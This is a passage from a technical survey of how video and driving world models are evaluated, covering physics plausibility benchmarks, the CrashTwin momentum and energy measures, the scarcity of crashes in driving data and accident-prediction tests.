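Training on scenes from Physics-IQ raises a model's score much more than training on other physics videos. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* fine-tuned a smaller Cosmos model on the benchmark's 66 centre-camera videos and tested it on the left and right views of the same experiments. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model scored 41.3 when generating from one image, compared with about 31 on the benchmark for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning of another model on 212,100 unrelated clips, many of them about physics, added only 0.15 points. The paper uses the first experiment to compare methods and keeps Physics-IQ videos out of its main training set, but the results suggest that a leaderboard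 entry could easily benefit from having seen the benchmark's scenes in training.

A trained judge creates a similar risk. *WorldModelBench* reports that training a video model to maximise the judge's score improves its results. Some of that improvement may be real, but a model trained this way also learns to exploit whatever the judge misses, so the same judge can no longer test it independently.

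### Whether plausibility scores predict usefulness

*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared video scores with performance in robot tasks. It tested 14 models on 500 videos of two-armed robots and averaged 16 measures into one score, EWMScore. Only two of the 16 measures concern physics, so a model that fell from full marks to zero on both would lose 12.5 points out of 100.

EWMScore correlated well with the ratings of 70 annotators (0.825). Its correlation was 0.600 with how useful the generated videos were for training a robot policy, and 0.360 with how well a robot performed when the model planned its actions. Both robot tests covered only six models each, too few to establish either figure, or the difference between them, with any confidence. But the results give no reason to assume that a video people rate highly is a good basis for control.

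Two of the models also served as test environments for five robot policies of different strength. Success rates in CtrlWorld correlated strongly with those in the reference simulator, while those in Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated more weakly. CtrlWorld had lower image quality (0.35 against 0.45) but followed the recorded arm movements more closely (0.48 against 0.29). Every policy had a higher success rate in both models than in the simulator, which Shang and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting on successful runs. None of the 16 video measures is designed to detect this bias, which makes policies seem safer than they are.

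*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar mismatch for models that predict touch as well as video. Genie Envisioner's touch predictions scored 0.456 on structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns in two images, and Vidar's scored 0.278. Yet the robot inserted an HDMI plug in 70 percent of trials with Vidar and in none with Genie Envisioner. In a separate test, the robot succeeded in 66 percent of trials when its controller received the true future frames, 33 percent when it received those frames in shuffled order, and 32 percent when it received no future frames. FID would be the same for the ordered and shuffled frames.

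Physical plausibility benchmarks are an indirect check for someone who wants to test a policy. WorldFailBench and WMBench compare robot trials inside a world model with reference trials, and separate action-fidelity tests measure whether a driving model's output matches the commands it was given.

### The case for cheap visual metrics

FVD, SSIM and pixel error don't require annotators or a VLM judge. They always give the same video the same score, whereas a VLM judge's scores may change when the model is updated. A developer can run them every few hours during training and quickly notice when the picture starts to blur or drift.

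Measures that compare the features of generated and real videos as sets, as FVD does, can also contain more information about motion than their critics suggest. JEPA similarity, one of WorldArena's visual measures, is of this kind. The four models that score highest on it also followed the recorded arm movements most accurately, and over all 14 models its rank correlation with arm accuracy is 0.85. The correlation is only 0.40 for the VLM judge's score for physical interaction. Veo 3.1, for example, ranked first with the judge and tenth for arm accuracy.

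This comparison is somewhat unfair to the judge. Veo received a text instruction, not the recorded path, so it may have shown a physically possible grasp by another route. JEPA similarity and arm accuracy are also both higher for videos that resemble the recordings, which favors a model trained on similar ones. But a tester does want that resemblance when the world model has to reproduce a known event.

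Picture quality also matters because visual faults can change what a policy does. Flicker, for example, can disrupt a vehicle's perception and tracking, and DrivingGen measures it with a metric from an automotive camera standard.

The main objection to metrics that need little computation is that small objects and brief events barely affect an average error. Suppose a distant car covers 0.1 percent of the picture, and its disappearance changes those pixels by half of the brightness range. The mean squared error rises by 0.001 × 0.5², or 0.00025. If the ordinary error is 0.01, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a common logarithmic version of this measure, falls from 20.0 to 19.9 decibels. Motamed and colleagues point out more generally that PSNR and SSIM are insensitive to whether motion and interactions are correct. Calculating the error only inside the boxes around road users would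 make the missing car far easier to detect with little extra computation, if a recording of the true future exists.

Metrics that take little compute are therefore most useful for comparing versions of one model on the same recordings. A clear drop in score is a good reason to reject a version early. A high score is much weaker evidence that the model simulates an impact correctly.

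## Measuring momentum and energy in generated car crashes

The laws of mechanics limit how a collision can end, so an evaluator can test a generated crash without footage of the true outcome. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CrashTwin for such tests, combining about 25,000 simulated and 12,000 real crash clips with software that estimates the cars' motion from video and checks their momentum and energy.

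### What a collision can and cannot change

Momentum is mass times velocity, and it has a direction. When two cars collide, they push on each other with equal and opposite forces, so one car gains the momentum the other loses and their total stays the same. Tyre friction does change the total, but over a fraction of a second this change is usually much smaller than the momentum the cars exchange. Their combined kinetic energy, ½*mv*² for each car, normally falls because crumpling metal absorbs some of it, and the impact cannot increase it.

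CrashTwin compares the two cars just before the impact with the same cars just after it, marked here with a prime:

momentum residual = |*p*′ − *p*| / Σ *m*|*v*|

angular residual = |*H*′ − *H*| / (|*H*| + ε)

energy gain = max(0, (*E*′ − *E*) / *E*)

Here *p* is the total momentum, Σ *mv*, and *E* is the total kinetic energy. *H* is the total angular momentum about the point of contact *c*:

*H* = Σ [*Iω* + *m*(*r* − *c*) × *v*]

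*Iω* describes a car's spin, where *ω* is its rate of turn and *I* is its resistance to turning. The other term describes the car's movement past the contact point, where *r* is the car's position. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Lower values are better for all three measures.

If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 20 m/s runs into an identical car at rest, the two cars have a total momentum of 30,000 kg·m/s and a total kinetic energy of 300 kJ just before impact.

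| Generated outcome | Speeds afterwards (m/s) | Momentum afterwards (kg·m/s) | Energy afterwards | Momentum residual | Energy gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cars lock together | 10 and 10 | 30,000 | 150 kJ | 0 | 0 |
| Both cars stop dead | 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 kJ | 1 | 0 |
| The moving car keeps its speed and the other matches it | 20 and 20 | 60,000 | 600 kJ | 1 | 1 |
| The cars pass through each other | 20 and 0 | 30,000 | 300 kJ | 0 | 0 |

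The last outcome is impossible but gets perfect scores. Neither car exerts a force on the other, so their momentum and energy don't change. The angular residual is also zero, because an object moving in a straight line at constant speed keeps the same angular momentum about any fixed point.

The coefficient of restitution is the speed at which two objects separate divided by the speed at which they approached. It is 0 when two cars lock together and 1 for a perfect bounce. For the cars that pass through each other it is −1, because their relative velocity is unchanged. Conservation of momentum and energy allows every value between −1 and 0. For example, if the moving car slowed to 15 m/s as it slid through the other car and left that car rolling at 5 m/s, both measures would still be zero.

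CrashTwin has four other measures that might catch this fault indirectly. Warping error tests how well the estimated pixel motion turns one frame into the next, and flow divergence tests whether a car seems to stretch or shrink. Identity stability measures how consistently a tracker recognises the same car, and appearance drift measures how much the car's appearance changes between frames. Some of these scores will probably get worse if the two cars blur together. But they may miss the fault if one car slides cleanly through the other, because the video may look as though one passed behind the other.

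A direct test would check whether the cars' reconstructed 3D boxes overlap. None of the seven measures does this, and the reconstruction may not be accurate enough for it. On simulated clips, the reconstructed distance between the cars is off by an average of 3.1 metres, more than the width of a car.

### Recovering speeds from ordinary video

The simulated clips come from CARLA, a conventional driving simulator, and cover seven types of junction crash drawn from American crash statistics. Two cars collide at speeds set between 25 and 50 km/h while a third follows and observes. The real clips come from dashcam and traffic-camera footage on public websites. Each test clip includes a text description of the impact. Simulator records or human annotators identify the colliding cars in the first frame.

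The software then processes each generated video in six steps:

1. A 3D tracker follows the two cars but often loses them during the impact.
2. A segmentation model outlines each car, which helps to join the broken tracks.
3. A depth model corrects each car's distance from the camera.
4. Another program estimates the camera's own movement, so the software can convert the tracks to fixed positions on the road.
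5. A Kalman filter smooths the positions and headings.
6. The software finds the first contact and compares the quarter-second before it with the quarter-second after it.

On simulated clips with known speeds, the basic tracker is wrong by 18 m/s on average and the full method by 4.1 m/s, still a large error for cars that approach at 7 to 14 m/s. Smoothing removes most of the error, but the filter assumes a nearly constant velocity, so it probably also softens the sudden change in velocity that the benchmark is meant to measure.

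CrashTwin requires both cars to be visible from outside, so it does not cover crashes of the ego vehicle, which matter most in a policy test. Chen and colleagues also leave out models that take the cars' bounding boxes as input, such as *Ctrl-Crash* (2025), because the boxes already determine much of the motion.

### Results for eight models

The open models generated videos for 300 simulated and 44 real scenarios, and the commercial models for 100 simulated and 16 real ones. The bottom row gives the scores for the reference footage.

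| Model | Momentum residual | Angular residual | Energy gain | Identity stability (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 0.683 | 0.763 | 0.605 | 0.674 |
| Hailuo 2.3 | 0.766 | 0.781 | 0.729 | 0.620 |
| Seedance V1 Pro | 0.773 | 0.784 | 0.721 | 0.601 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.774 | 0.801 | 0.746 | 0.723 |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 0.824 | 0.849 | 0.786 | 0.676 |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 0.889 | 0.895 | 0.859 | 0.613 |
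| Wan 2.2-5B | 0.890 | 0.898 | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 0.957 | 0.963 | 0.946 | 0.666 |
| Reference footage | 0.309 | 0.462 | 0.250 | 0.801 |

The Seedance figures are doubtful. On all seven measures, they match Hailuo's appendix figures for simulated clips alone to four decimal places. Hailuo's simulated and real results combine to give almost exactly its overall scores, so the mistake is probably in the Seedance row.

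Wan 2.2-5B has the best identity stability of the eight models but the second-worst momentum residual. *RigidBench*, which compares seven video models with exact simulated trajectories, similarly found that the models that predicted motion best often had the worst visual quality scores.

In one crash generated by Veo 3.1, two vehicles nearly stop at impact and then speed up again, as if they had gained energy from nowhere. The energy measure detects this only if the vehicles end up with more energy than they had before the impact. In a Hailuo video, a truck suddenly lines up with the car it has hit, and its sideways momentum disappears.

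Chen and colleagues showed ten graduate students pairs of videos that started from the same scene and asked which seemed more physically reasonable. Across 1,000 comparisons, the physics measures agreed with the students more often than conventional measures of visual quality did. *PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage in a wider range of scenes. Scores based on measured physical quantities had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for a VLM judge, which gave full marks 74 percent of the time.

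*PVBench* also suggests newer models still have trouble with collisions. Six models, including Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax H3, scored 19 to 30 out of 100 on mechanics and conservation laws. The researchers set the scoring thresholds by hand, so a score of 30 does not mean 30 percent of the collisions were correct.

A tester can measure and correct for excess bounce in generated car crashes if the error is consistent. *Motion Without State* found no such consistency in generated videos of a ball striking flat plates. For six models, it estimated restitution and friction from single bounces and used them to predict the bounces in scenes with three plates. This improved the predictions for only one model. In another test, balls rolled over 43 of 49 barriers higher than their starting point, which would require extra energy.

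### Measurement error and false contacts

A momentum residual of 0.31 for reference footage doesn't mean that real crashes violate conservation of momentum. On simulated clips, Chen and colleagues calculated the measures from the simulator's exact records and again from the video:

| Measure | From simulator records | From video |
|---|---|---|
| Momentum residual | 0.08 | 0.27 |
| Angular residual | 0.21 | 0.33 |
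| Energy gain | 0.00 | 0.21 |

Errors in the reconstruction therefore account for most of the momentum residual and all of the energy gain in these clips. The 95 percent confidence interval for an average momentum score is about ±0.04. Chen and colleagues point out that this is smaller than the typical gap between models, but it is much larger than the 0.008 difference between Hailuo and Veo. The interval also excludes systematic error, which could vary between models if some produce blurrier cars that are harder to track.

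Friction explains part of what remains. If the locked cars in the worked example skidded for a quarter of a second on a dry road, they would slow from 10 to about 8 m/s, which would give a momentum residual of 0.2 in an ordinary crash.

Wrong masses have a similar effect. The simulator supplies the masses for its own clips, but for real clips the software uses a typical mass for each vehicle type. Suppose the struck vehicle in the example is a loaded van of 3,000 kg and the software assumes 1,500 kg. It would be physically correct for the vehicles to lock together at 6.7 m/s, but the software would calculate a momentum residual of 0.33. These errors should have little effect on the ranking, because most of the clips are simulated and the software uses the same masses for every model.

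The rule for detecting contact causes a larger problem because it can count a near miss as a collision. For two cars 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high, the software registers contact when their centres come within about 6.1 metres of each other for three frames. The centres of cars passing safely in neighbouring lanes are often only 3.5 metres apart. Because neither car changes speed in such a near miss, its momentum residual would be close to zero.

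The rule can also place the impact too early. If one of these cars drives into the side of a stationary one at 10 m/s, their centres come within 6.1 metres about 0.3 seconds before the bodies touch, so the quarter-second that should show the aftermath would end before the crash.

All three measures are ratios, so a crash in uniform slow motion gets the same score as one at full speed. This matters if a tester wants to know how severe the impact was. *Motion Without State* found that gravity appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times as strong in a three-second clip as in an eight-second clip of the same scene, because models stretch events to fit the length of the video.

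### How clips without contact affect the ranking

When the software finds no contact, it assigns a penalty of 1.0 on all three measures. If this happens in a share *s* of a model's clips, and the remaining clips have an average residual *j*, the model's score is

*s* + (1 − *s*)*j*

Cosmos-Predict2-14B's momentum residual of 0.683 could therefore mean that its cars always collide but exchange momentum badly. It could also mean that they fail to meet in about half of the clips and collide realistically in the rest. Chen and colleagues do not report *s*, but their three measures allow a rough check. Suppose that whenever a model's cars do meet, its collisions score as well as the reference footage. Each measure then gives its own estimate of the share of clips without contact:

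| Model | From momentum | From angular momentum | From energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Predict2-14B | 54% | 56% | 47% |
| Wan 2.1-14B | 74% | 72% | 72% |
| Cosmos-Predict2-2B | 84% | 81% | 81% |
| Wan 2.2-5B | 84% | 81% | 82% |
| SkyReel-1.3B | 94% | 93% | 93% |

The close agreement suggests that the ranking may mainly reflect how often the cars touch in each model's videos. It does not prove this, because a model that generates collisions poorly could also do worse on all three measures. The *CrashTwin-Eval Files* do not include the generated videos, so an outside researcher would have to regenerate them to count the contacts.

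Chen and colleagues tested whether the ranking depends on friction or on the length of the measurement window. In both tests, only Wan 2.2-5B and Cosmos-Predict2-2B changed places, and their original momentum scores differ by just 0.001. But neither test can change the score of a penalized clip. Subtracting the largest plausible effect of friction lowered the momentum residual of Cosmos-Predict2-14B by 0.117 and that of SkyReel by only 0.013, as one would expect if few of SkyReel's clips contained a contact.

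The ranking is less stable when the simulated and real clips are scored separately. Among the seven models with separate results, Cosmos-Predict2-2B has the second-worst momentum residual on simulated clips and the second-best on real ones, although there are at most 44 real clips.

Reporting the share of clips without contact and then scoring only the actual collisions would be more informative. *GAUGE* (2026), a benchmark for simulators and video world models, does something similar with Newton's cradle, a row of hanging balls that passes an impact from one end to the other. It averages momentum transfer over valid swings and separately reports that six of ten model-prompt combinations produced no sequence in which the transfer could be measured.

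CrashTwin also does not measure how often a model would predict a crash on its own, because the text description already mentions the impact. When the prompt in *Motion Without State* likewise said that the ball would end up in a tray, it did so in 98 to 100 percent of videos for six of seven models. Simulations that continued the ball's generated motion put it in the tray 14 to 76 percentage points less often.

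### Further training on crash clips

Chen and colleagues further trained Cosmos-Predict2-2B on CrashTwin's training clips, with objectives that penalised unsteady motion and violations of momentum and energy conservation. The last column below shows how much of the gap to the reference footage this training closed.

| Measure | Before | After | Reference footage | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
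| Warping error | 0.024 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 94% |
| Identity stability | 0.613 | 0.775 | 0.801 | 86% |
| Appearance drift | 0.346 | 0.295 | 0.282 | 79% |
| Energy gain | 0.859 | 0.553 | 0.250 | 50% |
| Momentum residual | 0.889 | 0.648 | 0.309 | 42% |
| Angular residual | 0.895 | 0.730 | 0.462 | 38% |

The smaller model now has a lower momentum residual than the untrained 14-billion-parameter version. Flow divergence fell from 0.675 to 0.628, passing the reference value of 0.655, so the model went from slightly too much apparent stretching to slightly too little. The momentum residual fell most for right-angle crashes, from 0.95 to 0.61, and least for nearly head-on ones, from 0.84 to 0.65.

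In one example, the original model lets a van pass through another vehicle, while the trained model shows the vehicle being pushed aside. The average improvement is harder to interpret because clips without contact are penalized. By the same rough calculation as before, the share of such clips would have fallen from just over 80 percent to between 40 and 50 percent. The model may have learned mainly to bring the cars into contact, without getting much better at showing what happens next.

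Every simulated training clip and every test scenario ends in a crash. A model could therefore improve its score by learning to make any two approaching cars collide, so the researchers would also need to measure its false collision rate on near misses and ordinary traffic.

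## Missing crashes in driving data, and what models predict just before an impact

A world model has to learn from examples of crashes to predict one without a hint in the prompt, but the recordings used to train most driving world models contain almost none. In *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models*, published in November 2026, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested the effect of this lack of crash data by giving three models a frame recorded shortly before a real accident and checking whether the generated video contained the crash.

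### How many crashes the standard datasets contain

The Wisconsin team names nuScenes, OpenDV and NAVSIM as typical driving datasets and says they contain almost no collisions. This is plausible given their size. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* gives an average of about 500,000 miles between crashes for conventional cars. The table applies that rate to each dataset, assuming average speeds of 20 and 30 miles an hour for OpenDV and NAVSIM.

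| Dataset | Driving time | Distance | Expected crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes, before selection | 15 hours | 150 miles | 0.0003 |
| NAVSIM, before selection | 120 hours | about 2,400 miles | 0.005 |
| OpenDV, YouTube videos | 1,747 hours | about 52,000 miles | 0.1 |

Including crashes that nobody reports would roughly double these figures, which would still leave less than one expected crash in all three datasets together.

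Near misses are more common than crashes, and some developers look for them. For *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from drives in Boston and Singapore, favouring interesting moments, including potentially dangerous ones such as jaywalking. OpenDV probably has the opposite bias, because people who film scenic drives have little reason to keep a crash in the video. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Predictive Model for Autonomous Driving*, collected its videos from 43 YouTube users who regularly post high-quality driving tours.

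*NAVSIM* (2024) removes dangerous endings through its scoring rule. It rates a planned four-second path with the PDM score, or PDMS, which runs from 0 to 1:

PDMS = *NC* × *DAC* × (5·*EP* + 5·*TTC* + 2·*C*) / 12

*NC* is 0 if the ego vehicle causes a collision with another road user, and *DAC* is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. *EP* measures progress and *C* comfort. *TTC* is 0 if the time left before a collision, at the ego vehicle's current speed and heading, ever gets too short.

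The developers discard every scene in which the recorded human driver scores below 0.8, to filter out faulty annotations and ensure that each scene has an acceptable solution. But a driver who causes a collision scores 0 (or at most 0.5 if the car hits a fixed object), and one who fails the *TTC* check scores at most about 0.58. The filter therefore removes the crashes that the driver caused and the driver's closest calls. In the remaining test scenes, the human drivers pass the collision and *TTC* checks 100 percent of the time.

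### Rare events and missing endings

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, use the term "curse of rarity" for the difficulty of learning from safety-critical events that are very rare among a huge variety of driving situations. In a preprint of the same paper, Liu and Feng (2022) show how this affects training. A neural network learns by averaging over *n* examples, each of which suggests a change *Xᵢ* to the network's weights:

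average change = (1/*n*) Σ *Xᵢ*

Suppose the changes that ordinary driving examples make to a model during training cancel out on average. Only the critical examples, a share ρ of the total, then carry a useful signal, while the ordinary ones add noise. Liu and Feng prove that setting the ordinary examples' contributions to zero would leave the expected change the same and reduce its variance by a factor of at least 1/ρ. If one example in a million is critical, ordinary training needs about a million times as many examples for the same precision. The proof assumes that critical examples do not produce larger changes than ordinary ones. Liu and Feng warn that this may hold mainly early in training.

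They also warn against treating only crashes as critical. Training needs near misses too, because they show how a driver avoided the crash.

Crashes are rare, and driving datasets also underrepresent them because of survivorship bias. The drivers who record the data resolve most conflicts before impact, and filters such as NAVSIM's remove some of the rest. Making a dataset larger with the same kind of recordings therefore mostly adds conflicts that ended safely.

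In recorded driving, the ego vehicle also nearly always brakes when a pedestrian steps out, so a model can learn to associate pedestrians in the road with slowing down. The recordings contain almost no examples of what happens if the car keeps going, which the model has to predict when a policy under test fails to brake.

### Accident footage and its own biases

Several research groups have collected real accident videos. *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced MM-AU, which the Wisconsin team's neutral world model uses. *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge* (Moura, Zhu and Zvitia, 2025) introduced a smaller set from the dashcams of one company, Nexar.

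| | MM-AU | Nexar |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 11,727 | 1,500 |
| Content | Accidents in 58 categories | 400 collisions, 350 near misses, 750 normal drives |
| Origin | Four older datasets and video sites such as YouTube and Bilibili | Dashcams in the United States |
| Selection | Accident videos already in public collections or online | Hard braking or sudden acceleration triggers the recording |
| Timing labels | Average of 5 volunteers | Median of 10 annotators |

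At one crash per 500,000 miles, recording Nexar's 400 collisions would take about 200 million miles of driving. MM-AU is much larger because it draws on accident videos that other people had already published. People are probably more likely to upload a spectacular crash than a slow bump in a car park, so its mix of accidents is unlikely to match what happens on the road. About 86 percent of MM-AU's videos show sunny weather. Many also show accidents that the camera car only witnessed, whereas every Nexar collision involves the camera car. *BADAS* (2025), which presents a collision-prediction system, describes the inclusion of witnessed accidents as a basic mismatch with what a driving system needs, and re-annotates the major datasets to separate them from accidents involving the camera car.

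The Nexar dataset also has gaps. Moura and colleagues left out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists, motorcycles, animals and stationary objects, and kept only impacts at the front of the car. To protect privacy, they also dropped videos from the first and last two minutes of a trip. A driver who avoids a crash by steering gently may not trigger a recording. The dataset's 350 near misses are still valuable because they show dangerous situations that did not end in a crash.

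Neither dataset includes the full set of calibrated sensors found on a research car. Training a model to respond to the ego vehicle's path requires data on that path, so the Wisconsin team had to estimate it from the MM-AU video with depth and camera-tracking software. The labels also contain mistakes. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes an MM-AU accident in which a motorcycle comes to rest at frame 186, although the label puts the end at frame 140. A similar error in the labeled time of impact would seriously affect a test that starts half a second before the crash.

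### One hundred accidents, up to two seconds before impact

The Wisconsin team selected 100 accidents involving the camera car from MM-AU's validation set. They started predictions about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before each impact. Each model received a single camera frame and the camera car's recorded path, but no information about where other road users would go. It then generated 25 frames. Human reviewers marked each video as a collision or no collision without being told which model had produced it.

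The comparison models were Vista (2024) and GEM (2025). The researchers also tested all three models on collision-free driving, using 50 clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes.

| Model | Collision recall at 0.5 seconds (95% interval) | False collisions, MM-AU | False collisions, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vista | 9% (5–16%) | 2% | at most 1% |
| GEM | 12% (7–20%) | 2% | at most 1% |
| Neutral world model | 86% (78–92%) | 8% | at most 1% |

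Vista and GEM predicted more collisions as the starting point moved closer to the impact, but their recall remained low throughout. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers only seven metres in half a second, so uncertainty about the distant future cannot explain most of these misses.

The single input frame may explain some of these predictions, as it did in the hanging-lamp experiment. In one picture, a car close ahead could be standing still or moving as fast as the ego vehicle, so a safe continuation is sometimes physically possible. Vista and GEM might do better with several earlier frames.

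Each model also generated only one video per scene. Vista's 9 percent could mean that it reliably predicts nine of the accidents, or that it has a 9 percent chance of predicting each one. In the second case, ten independent videos per scene would show at least one collision in about 61 percent of scenes. A tester could then find many of the dangerous scenes by generating more videos, though the crash rate across those videos would still be far too low.

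### How the generated crashes were avoided

For the predictions that began half a second before impact, the reviewers sorted the collision-free videos into four groups:

- The ego vehicle leaves the path it was given, for example by stopping early.
- The vehicles move at similar speeds, so the gap never closes, or the scene freezes or degrades.
- The other road user brakes, speeds up or turns away.
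- The other road user vanishes.

Vista and GEM both most often predicted that the ego vehicle would leave its path and avoid the crash. These predictions, together with those in which vehicles matched speeds or the scene froze, accounted for nearly two-thirds of the 100 accidents. Another 9 to 12 percent ended in a collision, which leaves roughly a quarter in which other road users changed course or vanished.

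Models can miss the same crash in different ways. When a van crossed in front of the ego vehicle, the van vanished in Vista's prediction, while the ego vehicle stopped in GEM's. For a rear-end crash, Vista predicted that the lead car would keep pace, and GEM predicted that it would accelerate away.

A tester can detect some of these faults by comparing the ego vehicle's apparent motion with its commanded path, and a tracker may detect a van that vanishes in full view. A lead car that keeps pace is harder to identify as a fault because it looks like ordinary traffic, so the policy would get credit for a safe drive.

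### Training on accident footage

The researchers built the neutral world model from Stable Video Diffusion, a general video generator. They trained it on 7,700 routine clips from nuScenes and 7,939 clips from MM-AU, of which 6,194 contained crashes. Because most driving is straight, they repeated each clip that contained a turn five times. After this repetition, crash clips made up 41 percent of the training examples.

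They also changed how training weighs errors. Like the penalty on the ball's pixels in the Pong experiments, the change makes small but important objects count for more. Each part of the compressed picture gets the weight

*W* = 1 + *q*·*A*

where *A* is larger in areas covered by the bounding boxes of other road users, and *q* is 1 when boxes are available and 0 otherwise. The background keeps a weight of 1, so the model still learns routine scenery.

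It is unclear how much each change contributed to the higher recall. The researchers trained a version without the extra weight, but used it only to test how closely generated road users followed paths specified in advance. The weighted version followed them more closely, especially for pedestrians. A version trained only on the collision-free parts of MM-AU would have shown how much of the improvement came from training on crashes and how much from adapting to dashcam footage.

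The model can also generate scripted dangerous situations. The researchers gave one road user in each of 158 nuScenes scenes a new path that either created a conflict or avoided it. Vehicles moved sideways by about 96 percent of the requested distance and pedestrians by about 84 percent. At that rate, a pedestrian who should step two metres into the road would move only about 1.7 metres, which could turn a collision into a near miss.

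Higher recall came with more false collisions on MM-AU footage, at 8 percent against 2 percent for Vista and GEM. With 50 clips, that is four false collisions against one, a difference that could be chance. If the rates are right, the earlier formula gives a measured collision rate of 8.8 percent for a policy that crashes in 1 percent of scenarios, but the measured gap between two policies would still be 78 percent of the true gap, compared with 7 percent in Vista.

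The test for false collisions leaves out near misses, which look dangerous but end safely. The collision-free MM-AU clips come from the earliest part of each video, before anything unusual happens. A model that predicted a crash whenever another vehicle was very close could therefore do well on both these clips and the accidents. Near misses would reveal this weakness. Nexar's 350 near misses, which Moura and colleagues have labelled with the time of the event, would be a good place to start.

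The path given to the models may also reveal the crash. Each model receives the ego vehicle's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20 after the first, and the study's timing details imply about six frames a second. When the prediction starts half a second before impact, all four positions therefore appear to come after the impact. If the crash stopped the car or pushed it sideways, the path would show this. The neutral world model could have learned to recognise such paths from the crashes in its training data, but a policy's planned path would not contain this clue.

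### Choosing between two actions

Two further experiments avoid this problem because they also use paths that nobody has driven. The neutral world model generates one future for each of two possible paths, and a separate program scores the videos. The program detects other road users, estimates their distance from the ego vehicle and cuts the score sharply if one comes within half a metre. It also rewards suitable progress and smooth driving. The same program scores Vista's videos.

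In the first experiment, two driving policies each proposed a path for NAVSIM scenes. The researchers kept 200 scenes in which one path had a PDMS above 0.9 and the other below 0.2. Each policy had the better path in half of these scenes. Picking a path at random would give an average PDMS of roughly 0.5.

| Method of choosing | Average PDMS |
|---|---|
| Vista | 0.637 |
| Neutral world model | 0.783 |
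| Always the better path (oracle) | 0.959 |

These averages imply that the neutral world model chose correctly in roughly 77 to 82 percent of scenes, and Vista in 58 to 66 percent. This is a substantial improvement over Vista, measured on data from outside both training sets. However, it does not directly measure crash prediction, because a path can fail in NAVSIM by leaving the road, which the scoring program does not check. The other vehicles also follow their recorded movements, whatever the ego vehicle does.

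The second experiment used a Ford E-Transit van on a controlled route in Fitchburg, Wisconsin. A safety operator drove towards a point where a colleague pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a wheeled cart. The team ran six trials in February and March 2026, two of them with snow on the ground. In half the trials, the dummy came out from behind a parked vehicle.

The researchers took ten frames from each trial, five before the dummy began to cross and five while the operator was responding. The world models had to choose between continuing and braking, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the operator's action.

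| Stage | Correct action | Vista | Neutral world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crossing | Continue | 100% | 90% |
| During the crossing | Brake | 30% | 100% |

In one example from the crossing stage, the neutral world model scored continuing at 0.06 and braking at 0.98. Vista scored continuing at 0.75 and braking at 0.59, because the dummy in its video stayed about the same distance ahead of the moving van. The neutral world model made three mistakes, each time braking early, in the last frame before the dummy began to cross.

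The result fits the accident test, but the evidence is limited. The 60 decisions are effectively only six independent cases, because frames from the same trial look much alike. The van also approached at only 2 to 4 metres a second, and braking whenever a pedestrian was in the road would have been correct throughout the crossing stage.

### Other accidents and newer models

All 100 test accidents come from MM-AU, the same collection as the training crashes. MM-AU draws on several datasets and video sites, so a test accident could closely resemble a training example or even duplicate it. Testing the model on Nexar would show whether its 86 percent recall holds for different cameras and a different way of finding crashes.

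The short, low-resolution videos also make it harder to judge the result. At 512 by 320 pixels, a reviewer may have trouble telling a light impact from a very close pass. The study reports no measure of how often different reviewers agreed. Hiding the model names reduces bias, although reviewers may still recognise a model by its visual style.

The neutral world model would be slow to use in a closed-loop test because it takes about 23 seconds to generate 25 frames, or roughly four seconds of driving. It also uses only a front camera, so it cannot predict that a car is approaching from the side or behind until that car enters the camera's view.

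There appears to be no published test of this kind for the newer proprietary simulators, including Waymo's and XPeng's. CrashTwin includes newer general video generators, but its prompts state that a crash is coming. The low recall of Vista and GEM is therefore good evidence about those two models, and a reason to test other models before relying on them.

The closest recent comparison uses text instead of video. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) gives a language-based driving system a world model that predicts the consequences of an action among recorded human drivers. The world model detected 91 percent of collisions and raised false alarms for 10 percent of safe actions. Its training episodes came from cars driven by an automated system, not just from careful human drivers.

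Unlike the Wisconsin study, that study also tests a simple forecast in which every vehicle keeps its current speed. The driving system collided in 2.8 percent of episodes with the learned world model and in 1.8 percent with the constant-speed forecast. The difference is small enough to be chance, since in 10 episodes only the learned model led to a collision, and in 5 only the simple forecast did. Vehicles have little time to change course in the last half second before an impact, so a constant-speed forecast should predict most collisions if it has accurate positions and speeds. Running this forecast on the MM-AU accidents would show how many of the 100 crashes a video model with several input frames should be able to predict.

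## Vanishing vehicles, ignored commands and drift in long driving simulations

The accident tests covered about four seconds of generated driving, while the closed-loop tests in *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026), a report on the chipmaker's driving simulator, run for 20 seconds. In that time, small errors can build up, road users can leave view and return, and the driving policy can steer where no recorded driver went.

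### How errors grow with the length of a run

Suppose each step of a rollout adds an error of at most *ε* and multiplies the existing error by at most *L*. The error is at most *ε* after one step and *Lε* + *ε* after two. After *T* steps it is at most

*ε*(1 + *L* + … + *L*ᵀ⁻¹) = *ε*(*L*ᵀ − 1)/(*L* − 1)

If *L* is 1, the sum is *Tε*. The table shows the limit when each step adds 1 cm to the error in a car's position.

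| *L* | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.50 m | 1.00 m |
| 1.05 | 2.1 m | 26 m |
| 1.1 | 11.6 m | 1,378 m |

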